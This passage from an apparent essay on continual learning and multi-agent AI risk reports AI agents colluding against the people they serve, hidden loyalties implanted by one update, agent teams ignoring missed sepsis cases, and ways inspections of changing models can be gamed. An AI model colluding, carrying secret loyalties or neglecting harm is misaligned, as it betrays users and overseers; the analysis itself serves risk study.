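A retailer might have no overseer. Suppose it uses four specialists, for buying, pricing, delivery and complaints, and updates each one separately. All four read and write the same memory, and their training rewards them for the retailer's total profit.

Drexler's point about adding up utilities does not apply here, because the specialists all have the same utility function. They can still fail to coordinate. Suppose the buying and pricing specialists can each prepare for a sale or for normal trading. The retailer earns 10 if both prepare for a sale, 6 if both prepare for normal trading, and nothing if they differ. Once both have prepared for normal trading, neither can improve the result by changing alone. A note in the shared memory, such as "sale on Friday", solves the problem by letting them change together.

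If the four specialists shared an objective and communicated well, they would behave much like one agent in four parts. The agents in the OpenAI incident similarly shared a task and a message board, and they worked together coherently without a permanent leader.

The high learning costs that favour separate models could also lead those models to work more like one agent. Bradley points out that models from different providers can use the same written memory, whereas a company that wants to store the lessons in weights has to pay for training with each provider. If weight updates are expensive, shared notes become more attractive, and they let separately trained specialists act together.

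Drexler suggests keeping specialists separate by giving them conflicting roles, and argues that collusion becomes harder as a group grows larger and more varied. The retailer could reward one specialist for finding faults in the others' plans instead of for raising profit, train it differently, and limit what the others can tell it. Its different goal would make this critic a separate agent in a useful sense, which a separate update schedule alone would not do.

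### Opposed goals on the same weights

Conversely, one model can serve agents with opposing goals. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 for a part, a seller will accept anything above $80, and both use agents that run on the same general model. The provider may even process both agents in one batch. The buyer's agent still tries to lower the price and the seller's tries to raise it, because their instructions differ. The agents that competed for tokens in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments also shared one model.

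| Arrangement | Weights and updates | Leaders | Principals | Lasting goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher with a hundred specialists | Separate | One, for routing only | Many | None of its own |
| Overseer with a hundred specialists | Separate | One | One company | One |
| Four specialists with a shared memory | Separate | None appointed | One retailer | One |
| Buyer's and seller's agents | Shared | Two | Two | Two, in conflict |

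The buyer's and seller's agents are separate but not fully independent, because both are copies of one model. They share its blind spots, and an update to the model changes both at once. If Drexler is right that variety makes collusion harder, they might also collude against the people they serve more easily than two unrelated models would.

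## What each outcome implies for unipolar and multipolar risk

The second half of premise 6 is that having many models disperses power. Power over an AI system belongs to whoever can retrain it, give it orders or switch it off, so the costs of continual learning can affect the balance of power only if they affect ownership or competition.

### One decision-maker or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an extreme unipolar world a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could all qualify. In a multipolar world, several agencies remain independent at the highest level.

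A singleton "need not be monolithic", and could contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A million specialised AI services would therefore belong to a singleton if one government could overrule or shut down all of them. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a ruler, if everyone shares the same values or enforces the same moral code.

The number of models and the number of controllers can vary separately:

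| | One controller | Several controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Unified technology | One company's general model learns every job, and the company decides who may use it | Rival developers each run one general model, the usual arrangement in 2026 |
| Modular technology | Meta runs more than a thousand models behind Instagram | Hospitals, banks and insurers each own and update their own specialists |

One organisation can control many models without making the world unipolar. Meta controls every model behind Instagram but has no such power over its competitors. Control can also change hands without any change in the technology. If one bank buys nine others, ten separately trained models then have the same owner. Conversely, five governments could share a single general model and require four of them to approve every update.

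Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot. But if it turns bad, so does the whole civilisation. In a divided world, a badly run state may lose ground to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and good surveillance could make it permanent. In 2005, Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually.

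### How learning from users could help a leader

In his predictions for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expects continual learning to increase the returns to being ahead. The best model attracts more users, who give it more complicated work. Their feedback improves the model, which then attracts still more users.

Diminishing returns limit this effect, and a leader's advantage keeps growing only while customers keep switching to it. In the earlier illustration, every tenfold increase in experience halves what a model still has to learn. A leader with three times as many users as its rival would then have 28% fewer gaps in its knowledge. If its better model drew away enough customers to raise that ratio to nine, it would have 48% fewer.

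Patel also expects customers to switch providers less. Today a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once a model has spent months learning how an organisation works, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the provider could charge much higher prices. Patel somewhat overstates the contrast with today, when he thinks switching takes no effort. Most of the companies in the October survey that had replaced a model needed weeks of extra engineering.

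Lock-in would protect the leader's profits, but it would also make it harder for the leader to win the runner-up's customers. It could therefore preserve a handful of powerful providers instead of producing a single one. Newcomers would suffer most, because they would have neither customers nor experience.

Companies can resist by recording their lessons in portable written notes. Patel expects AI developers to respond with both rewards and penalties. They might subsidise customers who let the model learn from their work, much as Google gives away search, and withhold their best models from those who refuse.

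His third prediction concerns safety more directly. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from use, such a delay would deprive a developer of four months of learning, and a competitor with a slightly weaker model could use that time to catch up. Some of the time before release goes to safety testing, which developers would feel pressure to shorten.

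The pressure would be weaker if a developer could train the new model on records of its older model's work. But those records would be less useful for tasks that only the new model can do, and those tasks may matter most in a race.

This can also happen within a single field. A radiology model used by most of the world's hospitals would learn from more scans than its competitors. Specialisation might then lead to one dominant firm in each field, with considerable power over that field even though nobody dominates the whole economy.

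### When every copy changes at once

When all users share one model, its mistakes reach everyone, as do its lessons. Suppose each daily update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. A general model then fails all its users on about one day in a hundred. If a hundred specialists each serve 1% of the users instead, and their faults are independent, at least one fails on 63% of days, but more than five fail on the same day only about once in five years.

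On average, failures affect the same number of people under both arrangements. Specialists are safer if society can cope with small failures but not with a total one, since working services can sometimes stand in for a broken one. They may be more dangerous if a single failure is enough for a disaster. For example, if a hundred separately updated models can all give instructions for making a pathogen, there are a hundred chances for an update to damage the safeguards. A specialised tax model that never learned any biology would not add to that risk.

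Assuming that faults are independent also makes specialists look safer than they would be if they all started from the same base model, since they may then share its weaknesses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such correlated failures among the dangers of networks of similar agents. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI "minds" today, all trained on roughly the same data, and expects them to become more different as they learn from different experience. Regularly pooling what they learn would remove much of that variety.

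A controller could also misuse a shared model on purpose. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs help from many soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle. The report describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

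Pooled learning could make secret loyalties more dangerous, because one update could put the same hidden loyalty into every copy. But a head of state who controlled separate models for drones, policing and surveillance would not need a general model to attempt a coup. Specialised AI protects against a coup only if different people control the models and can refuse an order.

### Competition that nobody controls

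Many independent controllers can also produce an outcome that none of them wants. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies. It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies that let the software decide can negotiate and produce faster, so their competitors copy them. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow. People benefit at first from cheap goods. Eventually the companies no longer need human customers or workers, and they use up resources that people need to survive.

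Critch tells the story in several versions. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. Some banks automate to keep up, or the companies stop using banks. The ending stays the same because competition keeps pushing in the same direction. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who still get there if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. Shutting down one harmful company would leave a gap for another to fill, so he recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making each AI system safe.

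A good objection to this story is that an AI that really serves its company's shareholders should care whether they have food and air. A rich automated economy could provide both for a tiny part of its income, and companies that all dislike where they are heading have a reason to negotiate. For the story to happen, the companies would have to compete and also fail for a long time to reach an agreement. That failure could begin with reasonable decisions. For example, a board might tell its AI chief executive to consult it less often because a competitor's board has already done so. The AI would be following instructions, but the board would know less and less about what it was doing. This loss of oversight is more plausible than the extinction at the end of the story.

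*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept strict human oversight would fall behind those that did not.

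In the milder version of this future, people stay well off through investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

This process does not depend on specialised AI, since copies of one general model could replace workers just as well. Competition makes it hard to stop. A single controller could slow it down, but might not want to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* is among the scenarios that assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is doubtful if the economy or the state is breaking down, because data centres and chip factories depend on both. The milder version avoids this problem because its economy keeps growing.

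Separate systems can also cooperate when they are supposed to compete. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion, and distinguish it from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from conflict, in which their goals differ. Petrol stations in Germany began to use adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adopting the programs raised profit margins by 28%. The programs had probably learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable. They were much simpler than a language model, and having different owners did not prevent them from acting together against customers.

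The same report describes an experiment on conflict over shared resources, in which fifteen language models had to manage a fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even the best ones avoided a collapse only 54% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but each agent still had a reason to take more than its share.

A group of limited agents may also have abilities that nobody has tested. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this possibility "patchwork AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do). In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator writes the report, though none of them could do the whole job alone. A network could become general in this way without a release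 date that would prompt anyone to test it.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Such a cluster might act as a single agent even though its members have different owners. That would also undermine premise 6, because separate training and ownership would no longer guarantee separate power.

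### Safe agents in an unsafe team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In the main tests, a team had a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

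The agents could not achieve both goals. The test group contained 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average cost per patient was at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on one task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would do on another.

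On the sepsis task, the main cause appeared to be diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This behaviour explained much less of the gap on the news task.

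Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down what a safe system had to do, and one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. A similar arrangement helped teams of AI consultants, whose assignments ranged from managing factory waste to evading sanctions.

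The tests used only Anthropic's models, and a lower safety score could mean that a team had put more weight on the cost limit, which was also in its instructions. The result still matters for modular AI because all nine agents had the same weights, so dividing the work was enough to create the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams of separately trained specialists, which might do worse, since each would know less about the others' work, or better, since they might notice different faults.

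### When each agent serves someone else

Those agents at least shared a task. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, each person had a separate agent, and the token budget described earlier was one of four settings. The others were a queue of code changes before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. A single agent that served everyone got better overall results than a team in all four:

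| Setting and model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes, Opus 5 (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 (urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked) | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Clinic, GPT-5.6-sol (same measure) | 92.6% | 56.9% |

The clinic figures come from the harder cases, in which facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When all the facts came in one call, the gap for GPT-5.6-sol shrank to 4 points.

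The gaps had different causes in different settings. In the token-budget test, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent this request, but it had read the message into its context before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time.

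Different settings also needed different remedies. When the researchers reran group orders that had failed, Opus 5 teams got 46% right with no change and 73% when the software made the agent read its messages before ordering. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all cases, above the single agent's 84.3%, so separate agents need not do worse. A team lead helped with the token budget, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may not have one. For example, if the agents belong to rival companies, it is unclear who would appoint the lead.

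Appointing a lead agent improves coordination by giving one agent more authority, which is a small version of Bostrom's case for a singleton. But that authority can be limited to one budget or one piece of software, and a rule that every agent must read its messages needs no leader. Neither remedy requires anyone to hold decisive power over the world.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

These experiments used frozen models. If the agents kept learning, even a thorough test of the whole team would go out of date. At Davos, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said machine learning students learn to treat mixing training and testing as "almost a sin", Transformer reported. A model that learns after release mixes the two, so its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

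If each daily update has a 0.1% chance of damaging a safeguard, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is 31%. Testing before release cannot detect these faults, because the updates that cause them have not happened yet.

Patel concludes that governments should not lock in rules that single out the moment between training and release. If they want to evaluate developers' models, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. He adds that nearly all current safety techniques aim to make a frozen model behave well. He compares a model that keeps learning to a child who goes out into the world and may pick up a crazy ideology. The parents can only hope they have taught the child enough common sense.

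Regular inspections would cover changes that a single test before release misses, but they have several weaknesses:

- **Time between visits.** At the same 0.1% risk, the chance of a new fault between inspections is 3% for monthly visits and 9% for quarterly ones. On average, a fault would go unnoticed for half the interval, or about 45 days with quarterly visits. Developers would still need automatic tests of every update, like those Cursor runs on its coding model.
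- **Preparation.** A developer that knows the date could show inspectors a safer version. Unannounced visits would help, as would a check that the inspected weights match those in use.
- **The first release.** Until then, the developer can still withhold a dangerous model from everyone. Afterwards customers depend on it, and if the weights are public, nobody can recall them. Inspections are therefore a better addition to tests before release than a replacement for them.
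- **Private copies.** Inspectors could visit a few large developers, but not every firm that updates its own fork.

The last weakness would be more serious in a modular world. By the earlier estimates, a billion-token test costs at least $280 for the general model and $45 for a specialist. Testing a hundred specialists separately would cost $4,500, or less if each needed only a narrow test. But specialists can also fail in combination. After one changes, testing it with each of the other 99 at $45 a pair would cost about $4,500 more, and these tests could still miss problems that involve three or more models.

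A company that owns all hundred models can afford to test the combinations. If a hundred companies own them, each may test its own model and leave the combinations to someone else, much as the programmers in the sepsis team did.

Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think many agents could be easier to govern than one, because regulators can watch messages and payments between agents, whereas the reasoning inside a single model is hard to inspect. They propose an electronic market in which agents would need regular certification, and automatic brakes would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous. These controls depend on agents staying inside the market, but the market's economic value comes from affecting the world outside it. Safety checks also cost money, so unsafe agents could undercut safe ones unless customers would pay more for certified agents.

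### Tracing and undoing a mistake

When a general model causes harm, it is clear which model did it and who runs it. It is harder to trace the harm to something specific the model learned, because one update may combine records from millions of users and change many weights.

In a modular system, investigators can read the messages between services and may find the step where things went wrong. They may also find that every service did its job as specified. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They propose giving every agent an identity tied to a legal owner and recording its decisions in a log that nobody can alter. Such records would show who did what, but courts would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

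Restoring an earlier version is simple if the developer has saved one, but it removes everything the model has learned since. Suppose a quarterly inspection finds that a bad update went into the general model 90 days ago. The developer could restore the version from before that update and repeat the later updates without the bad data. At $17,000 each, these would cost about $1.5 million and take a thousand accelerators 16 days. A large company could afford that, but it would also need to have kept the data and be able to tell which part was bad. In the meantime, every user would have to choose between the faulty model and one that was three months out of date.

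With separate specialists, the developer could restore one and leave the rest alone, for about a sixth of the cost. But other specialists might have learned from the faulty one's answers, and would then need correcting too. A shared base with adapters has a similar problem, because adapters trained on the faulty base may not work well on the restored one.

Also, a developer can restore only the copies it runs. Firms that have downloaded a model or trained a private fork have to make the correction themselves, and some may not want to give up what their version has learned.
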